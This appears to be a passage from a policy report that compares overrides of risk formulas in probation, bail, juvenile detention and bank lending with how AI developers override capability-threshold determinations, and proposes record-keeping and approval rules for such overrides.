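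It is much more likely that the overrides contained almost no information about risk than that the officers were right and prevented the crimes. Officers contacted low-scoring people whom they had moved to high about three times a month, compared with once a month for other low-scoring people, and the probation office paid for treatment for more than half of the low-scoring people they overrode. This may have done some good. But to explain the table, it would have had to cut a rate of about 32% to 4% in one group, 11% in another and 21% in the third, each time matching the rate for people with the same scores whom officers had not overridden.

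The few downward overrides looked better. Of 20 people whom officers moved from moderate to low/moderate, two were arrested again, which is close to the usual rate for the lower level. With so few people, this could easily be chance.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), a larger study of the same system, followed 259,571 people for two years. Officers overrode the risk level in 10.6% of cases, and again nearly always raised it. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the people whose level officers changed, the AUC was 0.67 using the original levels and 0.56 using the adjusted ones.

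Much of this loss came from a single policy. Court rules encouraged officers to place people with sex offence convictions at the high level, at least until they had assessed them thoroughly. Officers placed 93% of the people they overrode on this ground at the high level, so the adjusted levels hardly distinguished between them, and the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Only 13.6% of this group had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. In effect, the courts had replaced a fairly good formula with a bad one, so these overrides are weak evidence about officers' individual judgment.

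Discretionary overrides, for which an officer had to write a justification, are a better test of officers' judgment. They lowered the AUC modestly, from 0.67 to 0.63. The headline figures for all overrides make that judgment look worse than it was.

*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) examined the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a risk tool used in Ontario. Without overrides, the tool predicted reoffending about as well for sex offenders as for others. Staff overrides made it less accurate, especially for sex offenders, because staff raised those offenders' risk levels too far.

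The table compares these results with those of three other studies that Cohen and colleagues review: Schmidt and colleagues (2016) on young Canadians, Guay and Parent (2018) on Canadian adults, and McCafferty (2015) on young people in Ohio.

| Setting | People | Override rate | Direction | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | Nearly all upward | Lower |
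| Ontario adults | 26,150 | 35.1% for sex offenders, 15.1% for others | Upward nine times as often as downward | Lower, especially for sex offenders |
| Young Canadians | 388 | 74% for sexual offences, 41.6% for others | All upward | Lower |
| Canadian adults | 3,646 | 6.5% | 61% downward | Lower |
| Young people in Ohio | 11,008 | 7% | – | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |

The study by Guay and Parent is an exception because staff lowered the risk level more often than they raised it. Accuracy still fell, so excessive caution cannot fully explain why overrides made predictions less accurate.

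The reasons that federal officers recorded for overrides suggest that they often counted the same fact twice. More than half of the reasons concerned facts that the PCRA already scores. The most common, given in a quarter of discretionary overrides, was a drug or alcohol problem. Meehl's "broken leg" exception doesn't cover such cases, because it is for facts that the formula leaves out. If the formula gives drug problems too little weight, the agency can change the weight for everyone.

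Other reasons for overrides had little to do with risk. Some officers raised the risk level of people on electronic monitoring or with unpaid fines, apparently because these cases take more work. Wormith and colleagues also found that staff in Ontario had adjusted risk levels because of characteristics unrelated to risk.

### Why officials err towards caution

An officer may have to explain leaving someone at low risk if that person commits a serious crime, but will probably never hear about supervising a harmless person too closely. Officials therefore have a reason to override a score to raise someone's risk level even when they have learned nothing that the score leaves out.

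Bail decisions offer some evidence for this explanation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Kentucky cases where judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases where they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. One interpretation is that judges get less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if an algorithm recommended it.

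Public attention can also make officials more cautious without making them more accurate. Some US judges must win partisan elections to keep their posts. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

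Criminal justice officials tend to override risk scores upward, which suggests that people tend to override in whichever direction carries less risk for themselves. Executives at an AI developer have different incentives, because caution usually costs their company money, so the pattern in criminal justice is no reason to expect them to be cautious.

### When nobody sees the outcome

Everyone in the probation studies was living in the community, so researchers could look for new arrests whether or not an officer had overridden the score. Bail is harder to study. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court and avoided a new arrest. Economists call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcome (the "label") is known only for the people selected for release.

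Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants with similar scores. A strict judge releases 60 and detains the other 40 because something about them seems worrying. Nine of the 60 then miss a hearing or commit a crime. The judge may have detained the 40 most dangerous defendants or 40 at random, and the records of the 60 cannot show which.

A second judge can help if the court assigns cases more or less at random, so that both judges see similar people. Suppose the second judge is more lenient and releases 90 of another 100 defendants. These are the same sort of people as the strict judge's 60, plus 30 whom the strict judge would have detained. If 21 of the 90 get into trouble, the additional 30 account for about 12 of them, a rate of 40%, and the strict judge was right to worry about these people. If only 14 get into trouble, the additional 30 account for about five, and the strict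 judge's suspicions were nearly worthless. Researchers still have to estimate what would have happened to the ten people whom neither judge would release, and assume that the judges rank defendants in roughly the same way.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for measuring the quality of overrides despite this problem, and applied them to bail judges in a US city. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

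The researchers found some evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. This fits Meehl's account of when to override, and it means a complete ban on overrides would have prevented some good decisions.

However, this finding would be hard to use in deciding whom to trust. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and presumably few of them thought so. A court could identify the good judges only by comparing the results of many decisions. That is possible for judges, who hear many bail cases, but not for executives who make a few determinations a year.

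Employers face the same problem, since they never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced it at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that had the test with those still waiting for it. In an earlier draft, they reported that testing increased the time new employees stayed in the job by about 15%.

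Managers could still hire someone with a worse test result over someone with a better one. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar groups of applicants and found that those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner, on average. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something valuable in an interview, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

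Length of stay is only part of what makes a good employee, so a manager might sensibly prefer an excellent worker who leaves after six months to a poor one who stays for a year. The result also describes managers on average and, like the bail study, doesn't rule out that some made good exceptions.

AI developers have a selective-labels problem too. If a company holds a model back, nobody learns what people would have done with it, just as nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers could partly solve this problem in studies of judges and employers because they could compare many similar cases and many decision-makers.

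### Overrides that serve another aim

All of these studies evaluate an override by whether it improved a prediction, but officials may have good reasons to override a score even when they believe the prediction.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined what happened when judges in Virginia began to receive risk scores for people convicted of felonies. An earlier version (2019) reported that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. However, the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time. The 2024 version also found no detectable reduction in imprisonment.

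Judges' discretion was part of the reason. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which the researchers call "suggestive of alternative objectives". In particular, they were lenient towards young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do, so a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count this leniency as an error.

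Similarly, the tools that juvenile detention staff use to decide whether to lock up an arrested child usually measure the risk of another offence and of missing court, but not whether the child is suicidal. Staff who keep a suicidal child with a low score in custody overnight are not disputing the score. However, Steinhart (2006), in *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment*, a guide for local officials, warns that staff have often misused the child's own protection as grounds for detention, and argues that a clinic or hospital is normally a better place for such children.

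An override may also correct an unfair score, though staff can sometimes fix the formula itself. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the detention tool added 7 points for having no known community ties, on a scale where 12 points meant detention. Officials noticed that this counted heavily against Latino children, some of whom did not want to reveal where their undocumented parents lived. They cut the penalty to 3 points and kept monitoring its effects. The change helped every child who received the penalty, including those whose case went to an unsympathetic officer.

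Public confidence is a weaker justification. A probation service might argue that voters would not accept light supervision of sex offenders, even those with low risk scores, and that losing public support could destroy the risk assessment system. That may be true, but time spent supervising people who are unlikely to reoffend leaves officers less time for people who are more dangerous. And because the service records the override as a higher risk level, later readers of the file will think the person is more dangerous than they are.

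An override can therefore be justified by aims other than accuracy, but officials who have such an aim should record it rather than change the prediction to suit it. The same applies when an AI developer decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The benefits of a release or the behaviour of competitors may affect what the company should do about a dangerous model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

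### Ceilings, signatures and lists of reasons

Some agencies have tried to control overrides without banning them. The most detailed rules come from the Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative, a programme of the Annie E. Casey Foundation that has helped American counties and states lock up fewer children. Staff at its sites give each arrested child points for the alleged offence, past offences and similar facts. In Virginia, a child with fewer than 10 points should go home, one with 10 to 14 should go to an alternative such as supervision at home, and one with 15 or more qualifies for secure detention.

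Steinhart, who advised the initiative, describes how its sites should handle overrides that detain a child whose score is below the cut-off:

- **A ceiling on the rate.** The National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a research organization, proposed a maximum of 15%. The initiative's advisers generally suggested 15% to 20%, though the foundation never made this a formal limit. A rate above 25% means that the system needs immediate repair.
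- **A specific reason.** Staff choose from a checklist on the scoring form. "Danger to others" is too vague, but a threat to harm someone after release would qualify. The form has a line for other reasons, and managers should watch how often staff use it.
- **A supervisor's signature.** The supervisor approves each override on the same form.
- **Monitoring.** Managers track which members of staff override the score and why.

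Whether the override rate exceeds the ceiling depends on which children are counted in the total. Suppose 1,000 children arrive in a year, 600 of them score below the cut-off for detention, and staff detain 180 of those 600. The override rate is 30%, well above the warning level. A manager who divided by all 1,000 children would get 18% and appear to be within the target. Steinhart insists on the first calculation because staff can only make this kind of override for children who score below the cut-off.

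A county can also reduce its recorded override rate without changing what happens to children. It could add offences to its list of mandatory detentions, which apply whatever the score, or say that a child held overnight has not yet been "detained". Steinhart warns against both. They are equivalent to an AI developer redefining a threshold, because the child is still held but the records no longer show an override.

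Stricter supervision of staff cannot prevent some overrides. Staff at sites that had not yet set up any alternative to detention often locked up children whose scores called for one. Other children stayed in custody because their parents could not leave work to collect them. A county that records these reasons separately can discover that it needs a home supervision programme or more help for parents.

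There is encouraging but limited evidence that such rules work. New sites often began with override rates above 50%, and Steinhart reports that several lowered them by recording reasons for overrides, requiring supervisor approval, trying to reach parents and making better use of alternatives. Because they combined several measures, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. A lower override rate also shows only that staff followed the tool more often. To know whether their decisions improved, a site would have to compare what happened to the children.

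No one knows the right limit on override rates either. Cohen and colleagues found only suggestions from the developers of risk tools, ranging from 2% or 3% of assessments to 10%, and called for research to calculate a better figure. The right limit presumably depends on how good the tool is and how often real exceptions occur, so there is no reason to expect one limit to suit every agency.

Nebraska's experience shows how a checklist can fail. Between September 2013 and August 2014, 578 of the 1,191 children detained there had scored low enough for release, according to the advocacy group Voices for Children. Staff gave "other" as the reason for 65.8% of the overrides, and their most common explanation was that the child might run away, although the risk of missing court is one of the two things such tools are supposed to measure. Nebraska's records show that many of these overrides probably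 counted the same risk twice, as with the federal probation officers.

The federal probation system had most of these controls throughout the period Cohen and colleagues studied. Overrides were supposed to be rare, and the policy listed four permitted grounds: sex offences, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and a serious criminal history at a young age. Officers had to justify any other reason in detail, and a supervisor had to approve every override. The override rate stayed at about 10%, and the overrides still made predictions worse.

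Supervisors may have stopped some even worse overrides, which these figures would not show. But a supervisor's approval adds little protection if the supervisor shares the officer's fear of blame. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports a more troubling example from US immigration detention. After June 2017, when the detention tool could no longer recommend release, officers rejected its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who had decided to release someone, so their reviews made it harder to correct the tool.

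In the federal system, the list of permitted reasons for an override was itself a problem. It included sex offence convictions, so officers could override the score of almost anyone who had one, and they did so for 77% of people whose most serious conviction was for a sex offence. A list like this limits overrides effectively only if the reasons on it are good, and someone has to check them against outcomes.

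Research on the recorded cases showed that the PCRA could predict reoffending by people with sex offence convictions, and that many of them had lower rearrest rates than other people under supervision. The federal system then changed its policy and now requires officers to finish a thorough background investigation before they assign these people a supervision level. The approval rules had not prevented years of poor overrides, but the records made it possible to find and correct the mistake.

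Cohen and colleagues advised against forbidding overrides. Officers who could not change a risk level might ignore it and supervise people as closely as they liked, or adjust the answers they entered until the tool gave the level they wanted. Either would be worse than an open override, because the records would wrongly show officers following the formula, and researchers could no longer learn from the cases where they departed from it.

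## Bank lending: overrides that must be justified, recorded and checked

Bank regulators also let people override a formula, but under detailed rules. A bank grades each business borrower by how likely the borrower is to default, usually starting from a statistical model. Regulators care about these grades because a bank with its supervisor's permission can use them to calculate how much capital it must hold to absorb losses. If the bank grades borrowers too generously, it holds too little capital, and other people may have to pay when loans go bad.

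Banking is therefore a closer parallel to AI development than probation is. Probation officers protect themselves by raising the risk level, whereas a bank, like an AI developer, usually gains from finding that the risk is low.

### What the rules require

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards that its members put into national law. Its *IRB approach* gives the conditions under which a bank may use its own ratings. If experts assign the ratings, the bank must state in advance which officers may override them, when, and by how much. If a model assigns them, the bank must monitor every case in which someone overrode the rating, left out a variable or altered an input. It must also name the people who approve overrides and separately track how loans with overridden ratings turn out.

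The words about inputs matter because an officer who wants a better grade could leave the model's answer alone and enter a higher sales figure. Cohen and colleagues feared that probation officers would do something similar if they lost the power to override. The Basel standard requires the bank to monitor changes to both the inputs and the model's answer. The bank also may not move borrowers between rating systems to reduce its capital requirement, which the Committee calls "cherry-picking". Heron's developer did much the same when it dropped a test and kept the rest of its rule.

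The Basel Committee takes a middle position between expert judgment and formulas. It accepts that models avoid some human errors, but notes that they use only part of the available information. A bank that combines models with human judgment must have written guidance on how to do so, and its staff must consider relevant facts that the model ignores. This second requirement is close to Meehl's broken-leg argument for overriding a formula.

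In the European Union these requirements are law. Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to document when staff may override a rating and who approves overrides. Banks must record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how those loans performed, both overall and for each person who made overrides. For loans to companies, governments and other banks, Article 173, as adopted in 2013, adds that someone who does not directly benefit from the lending must complete or approve the rating, and that the bank must review it at least once a year.

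The European Commission (2022) has told supervisors to verify that a bank's policy sets out the permitted grounds for overrides and their maximum extent, and that each justification refers to those grounds. The people who give final approval must not be involved in making the loans, and their pay must not depend on lending. Their senior managers must report to a different member of the bank's management body from the one responsible for lending. Supervisors must review the overrides and the reasons for them, and question the staff in writing or in person. They may also run their own tests on the bank's data.

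A bank that does not meet the requirements must produce a plan to comply or show that the failure is immaterial. Otherwise its supervisor will reconsider whether it may use its own ratings, and can make it hold more capital in the meantime.

### One loan, from grade to review

Suppose a bank sorts borrowers into eight grades, the fewest the Basel standard allows, with the last for borrowers already in default. About 1% of borrowers in grade 4 default within a year, and about 2% in grade 5. Alder Packaging, an invented manufacturer with annual sales of €60 million, asks to borrow €5 million. The bank's model puts Alder in grade 5, based on its latest accounts and a scored questionnaire about its management.

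The loan officer proposes grade 4. Under the Basel formula for corporate loans, this would reduce the minimum capital for the loan from about €408,000 to €328,000, if the bank expects to lose 40% of the money in a default and the loan has two and a half years to run. The officer's reasons are that Alder signed a four-year supply contract after its accounts closed and that its managers are unusually good.

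A credit risk officer in another department makes the decision. She rejects the point about the managers because the questionnaire already covers it, and counting it again would repeat the probation officers' most common mistake. The model could not take the contract into account, so she reads it, confirms that the customer cannot cancel in the first two years, and approves the override.

| Entry | What the bank records |
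|---|---|
| Model's grade | 5 |
| Final grade | 4, the largest improvement the policy allows |
| Reason code | E1: documented event since the last accounts |
| Evidence | The signed contract |
| People responsible | The loan officer who proposed it and the credit risk officer who approved it |
| Next review | Within 12 months |

A reason code is a short label from a fixed list that lets a bank sort thousands of overrides by reason. *Model Management Best Practices*, by the credit-scoring company FICO, advises banks to give every override a code and to avoid vague codes such as "miscellaneous". Nebraska's detention staff used a similarly vague code, "other", for most of their overrides.

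Eleven months later the bank reviews the rating. Alder's new accounts include sales under the contract, so the model now gives grade 4 by itself and the override ends. If Alder had defaulted instead, the bank would have had to record when and why, and keep that record with Alder's rating history.

### Whether the overrides were right

Alder's survival is very weak evidence that the override was right, because 98% of borrowers in grade 5 also survive the year. The bank has to look at many similar cases together. Suppose that over several years it moved 3,000 loans from grade 5 to grade 4, and an earlier version of its policy allowed good management as a reason.

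| Reason for the better grade | Loans | Defaults within a year | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented event since the last accounts | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Strong management | 2,000 | 42 | 2.1% |
| All | 3,000 | 52 | 1.7% |

Borrowers upgraded because of a documented event defaulted about as often as others in grade 4, so the officers were right about them. Those upgraded for strong management defaulted about as often as ordinary grade 5 borrowers, so their overrides only reduced the capital the bank had to hold. The bank could see this difference only because it had recorded the reason for each override, since the combined default rate of 1.7% didn't show it.

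It also needed many loans. If the true default rate for the first group were 2%, the bank would see ten or fewer defaults among 1,000 loans only about 1% of the time. With 100 loans, it would expect one default if the officers were right and two if they were wrong. Even if they were wrong, it would see one or none about 40% of the time. These figures assume that defaults are independent, but many firms fail together in a recession, so in practice the bank needs records from both good and bad years.

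The same records can help to separate honest error from self-interest. If officers are merely bad at judging borrowers, both their upgrades and their downgrades should be inaccurate. If their downgrades prove accurate but the borrowers they upgrade still default at the rate the original grade predicted, the bank is probably raising grades to save capital or make loans. A supervisor would still want to read some of the files, because officers might have better information about borrowers' problems than about their strengths.

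According to the EBA guideline text in the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, European banks should also regularly compare how well the model predicts before and after staff override its results. If overrides make predictions significantly worse, the bank must correct how staff use overrides. Cohen and colleagues made the same comparison for probation and found that overrides made predictions worse.

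These rules are good evidence of how to check bankers' judgment, but they don't show whether that judgment is good, because neither the Basel standard nor the Commission's regulation reports how often overrides prove right. Both were written on the assumption that an override could prove right or wrong, and they leave each bank to find out which and its supervisor to check.

### What a high override rate means

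If a bank's staff constantly override its model, the staff may be careless or the model may be bad. Regulators want the bank to consider first whether the model is at fault. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted assets* (2017), which are still in force, require banks to monitor override rates for each group of borrowers whose default estimates they set together, and to improve the model if there are many overrides. (PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.) The European Commission likewise requires supervisors to check that neither the number of overrides nor the reasons for them point to a serious weakness in the model.

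American regulators went further in their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. In the version published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (2024), a model often needs revision if the override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve its performance. For example, if loan officers have correctly upgraded 1,000 borrowers because of new contracts, the bank should add recent contracts to the model so that every borrower with one benefits, even if their loan officer forgot to ask about it.

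An override rate alone cannot show whether the bank's model needs improving or its overrides rest on poor grounds. In the example above, only the default records showed that the documented events were a reason to improve the model and the claims about management were a reason to stop accepting that ground. The ceilings on overrides in juvenile detention have the same limitation.

Banks must add a margin of conservatism to their estimates when their data or methods are deficient, but the Commission warns that they should not use this margin as an alternative to correcting the model. AI developers who make one precautionary designation after another have a similar problem, because their safeguards may protect the public while the developers still cannot use their tests to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

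### American credit scoring and the guidance of 2026

Banks often use a credit score with a cut-off when deciding on loans to consumers and small businesses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, defines two kinds of override in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override rejects one who scored above it. The rate for each is a share of all applicants who scored on that side of the cut-off. In the terms used for AI models, approving a low scorer is a downward override, since a low credit score means a high risk.

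Some banks replaced the cut-off with a band of scores, such as 190 to 210, and sent everyone inside it to an analyst. They then left these applicants out of their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to treat the top of the band as the cut-off when counting overrides. Suppose 4,000 applicants score below the band and the bank approves 80 of them, while 1,000 score inside it and analysts approve 700. The low-side override rate is 2% (80 out of 4,000) by the bank's method and 15.6% (780 out of 5,000) by the OCC's.

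Google DeepMind's framework has a similar band between the alert threshold and the critical level. Under the OCC's method, the company would have had to count an override each time its staff cleared a Gemini model that had reached the alert threshold.

The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. Banks make policy overrides when management has set a special rule for certain applications, informational overrides when they know something the score leaves out, and intuitive overrides on what the OCC called "gut feeling". The OCC expected banks to set a maximum rate, measure how each category performed, and phase out any overrides they could not show to be effective. Examiners had already found excessive overrides at some banks. They also looked for discrimination by checking whether banks had refused applicants from protected groups while granting overrides to others with similar scores.

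Banks can check low-side overrides by waiting to see who repays, which the OCC said could take as long as 18 to 24 months. High-side overrides raise the selective-labels problem again, because the bank cannot observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

Much of this American guidance is no longer in force. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in a joint decision with the OCC and the FDIC, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. It still recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts senior enough to get a model changed, and still advises banks to compare predictions with outcomes.

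The guidance sets no enforceable standards, however, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies wanted banks to fit their controls to their own size and risks, which is reasonable for a small lender with a few simple models. But a bank can now drop its separate record of overrides without departing from any specific instruction in the guidance. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but the agencies plan to consult on them.

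### What AI developers lack

Banks can check their overrides because they make many similar decisions. A developer that made 20 determinations a year would need 50 years to reach the 1,000 cases in the example, even if every determination were an override. By then, the early models would have little in common with the later ones.

For most loans, the bank also learns within a few years whether the borrower could repay, and a default has a definition and a date. A repaid loan is evidence that an override was sound, but an AI developer cannot treat the absence of an attack as equivalent evidence.

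Finally, a bank's supervisor can inspect the bank's files, question the person who approved an override and withdraw the bank's permission to use its own ratings. The bank would then have to calculate its required capital by a standard method that leaves it much less discretion. The EU's AI Office is the closest equivalent for AI developers, but it can't impose a standard method on a developer whose judgment it no longer trusts, because nobody has yet devised one for measuring how dangerous a model is.

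## Caps, records and escalation: what a rule for overrides should contain

European bank rules already contain most of what an AI developer would need in a rule for overrides. The table compares them with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's framework, and the limits xAI set in August 2025, which the Future of Life Institute summarized in a comparison of safety frameworks.

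| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI | European banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fix cut-offs in advance? | Mostly not | Yes, but staff may move an alert threshold after a model reaches it | Yes, for automated tests | Yes, two numeric limits | Yes, with the permitted grounds for overrides and their maximum size |
| Who may override? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named | Chief executive or a designee | Nobody, unless xAI changes the limit | Named approvers who take no part in lending |
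| In which direction? | Either | Either | Either | Upward only | Either |
| What does it write down? | Its reasoning, in a risk report | A safety case, for a model at a critical level | The Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasons | Test scores | Every override, the reason and the people responsible |
| Whom does it tell? | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, afterwards; staff; the public, with redactions | Governments, in some cases of serious danger to the public | Staff who ask; the public, for major releases | The public, through model cards | The supervisor, on inspection |
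| Does anyone check the decision later? | Outsiders check the procedure about once a year | The company checks yearly that it followed its framework | Only if the board chooses to | – | Yes, against defaults |

The developers differ most from the banks in the last row, because a bank has to find out whether its overrides were right, while a developer can follow its procedure perfectly and still clear a dangerous model. Anthropic comes closest to checking the decision itself, because it must discuss in its risk reports whether certain past decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. xAI's limits are the firmest, but the Future of Life Institute found that they were not tied to any particular threat or safeguard, so staff can't tell from a failing score what to fix.

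Only xAI's limits treat the two directions differently. The other developers could reasonably do so too, because the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences.

### How sure a developer needs to be

A developer can miss, which means leaving a model without safeguards when it has crossed the threshold. It can also raise a false alarm, which means applying the safeguards to a model that has not crossed. Let M be the average cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability, on all the evidence, that the model has crossed. If correct decisions cost nothing, withholding the safeguards costs p × M on average and applying them costs (1 − p) × F. Withholding is the better choice only if

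p × M < (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p < F / (F + M).

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million in delays, lost customers and blocked research. A miss adds a 1-in-200 chance of a disaster that does $200 billion of damage, so it costs $1 billion on average. If p is 5%, withholding the safeguards costs $50 million on average and applying them costs $19 million. The company should apply them, even though the model is probably below the threshold. If p is 1%, withholding them costs $10 million and applying them costs about $20 million, so the company can leave them off.

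Given these consequences, upward overrides should require much less evidence than downward ones. Suppose a model scores below every cut-off and the company puts p, the probability that it has crossed the threshold, at 1%. Then a biologist notices something worrying in its answers. If a model that has crossed the threshold is twice as likely to produce such answers as one that has not, p rises to about 2%, which is enough to justify safeguards. Now suppose that the scores are above the cut-offs and p is 40%. To lower p to 2%, the company needs evidence that is about 33 times as likely if the model has not crossed the threshold as if it has, and a biologist's hunch will hardly ever be that strong.

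The cost ratio is the weakest part of this argument, because nobody knows how much a miss raises the chance of disaster. The table shows how much depends on that increase, with the cost of a false alarm held at $20 million.

| Added chance of a $200 billion disaster after a miss | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Withhold safeguards only if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 times | 17% |
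| 1 in 200 | 50 times | 2% |
| 1 in 20 | 500 times | 0.2% |

Informed people could defend any of these rows. Downward overrides need stronger evidence in all of them, because a miss always does more harm than a false alarm. But the ratio may be much lower for a threshold that requires a company to halt development, since a needless halt could cost billions of dollars. A company should therefore set a separate limit for each threshold before it has a model to release.

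False alarms also hurt people outside the company, such as researchers whose work the filters block. And if a developer designates every new model as dangerous, its staff and the government can't use the designation to identify the models that really are, and they may not prepare for them.

Expensive safeguards also give developers an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy, since a crossing could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Exempting vetted researchers from filters weakens this incentive, because a false alarm then does less harm.

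Also, no one can measure p precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so the formula is more useful as a standard of proof. Before a company removes safeguards that its tests call for, it should have evidence that rules out the capability, not just mixed evidence.

### What a cap can do with 12 decisions a year

Some juvenile detention sites cap the rate of overrides, and American regulators used to expect banks to do the same. An AI developer makes too few determinations for a cap to work the same way. If it makes 12 a year and caps downward overrides at 10%, the cap allows one. If it counts only the models whose scores indicate a crossing, as Steinhart's method for detention would require, and there are four of them, the same cap allows none.

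Chance has a large effect on numbers this small. Suppose one determination in ten involves a genuine exception. A company that overrode its tests only in those cases would still exceed a cap of one override a year in about a third of all years. A company whose executives wanted to override a quarter of their results would stay within the cap in about one year in six.

A clean record also proves little. After ten overrides with no known error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 26%, because if 26% of overrides were wrong, ten in a row would still turn out right about 5% of the time. A company that made one override a year would need ten years to reach that bound. To show that the error rate was below 5%, it would need 59 overrides without an error. Five developers that each made one override a year and pooled their records would take about 12 years to reach 59.

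These figures also assume that the company discovers every error. If it would discover only half, the upper bound after ten overrides doubles to about 52%. A developer may well miss more than half, because it faces the same selective-labels problem as judges and employers.

A cap also limits how many overrides a company makes, but not how serious they are. One mistaken override for the year's most capable model could do more harm than several for minor updates. Executives allowed only one override would be tempted to save it for their most commercially important launch.

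A cap on overrides is more useful as a trigger for review than as a hard limit. If a company makes a second downward override within 12 months, its board could commission an outside review of the overrides and the tests. Bank regulators similarly treat frequent overrides of a bank's model as a possible sign that the model is flawed.

A limit on the size of each adjustment is better suited to AI developers, because it works even for a single decision. A bank can limit its officers to improving a borrower's grade by one step. A determination is yes or no, but the safeguards that depend on it can be relaxed in stages, which gives the developer a chance to notice a mistake at each stage. A company could first exempt more vetted laboratories from its filters, then relax the filters for everyone. It could leave the protection of the model's weights until last, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

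Staged changes have the disadvantage of being slow when the exception is real. But if a faulty test produced the high score, the company can repair the test and rerun it, and may then not need an override.

### What the company should write down

A developer with few overrides cannot learn much from its error rate, so it depends more on good records of each decision. Five rules would cover most of the problems in the published cases:

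- Before testing, staff register the tests, the cut-offs, how the results combine, and how much effort they will put into elicitation. They also register their estimate of p for a model that exceeds the cut-offs.
- Anyone who proposes an override gives a reason from a fixed list and attaches the evidence. The reason has to be a fact about this model and not an objection to the test itself.
- Everyone who takes part in the decision writes down a view and an estimate of p before the group discusses it. The final record includes any dissent.
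- Every downward override has an expiry date, at most six months away, and a list of events that would end it sooner.
- When the company retires a test or redefines a threshold, staff score its latest models under both the old and new rules. If the change clears a model that the old rule would have caught, the company logs it as a downward override, and it needs the same approval.

The last rule matters most, because companies have usually avoided declaring overrides by reinterpreting their tests and thresholds. Its main drawback is that staff must keep running some outdated tests. They could stop after two rounds in which the old and new rules produced the same results.

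The Frontier Model Forum objects to preregistration because testers often discover flaws only after they start, and that objection also applies to the first rule. The company could allow changes during testing as long as staff record the time, the reason and any scores they had already seen. An outsider could then tell whether a change fixed a flaw in the test or was made to get the result the company wanted.

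A company can also specify in advance what evidence would justify a downward override. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this for biological weapons. If a model performs about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the company presumes that the model has reached the risk tier. It may drop the presumption if later evidence, such as a study of novices in a real laboratory, indicates otherwise. The company can still use its judgment, but it cannot decide after seeing the scores that some easier kind of evidence is enough.

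METR's draft, which mainly follows the European Code of Practice, also requires a company to keep detailed records of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing a model. The company must keep track of key decisions too, but it need not have documents about them ready. An override register should meet the stricter standard set for evaluations and safeguards, since someone who joins the company in three years may need to know why it cleared a model.

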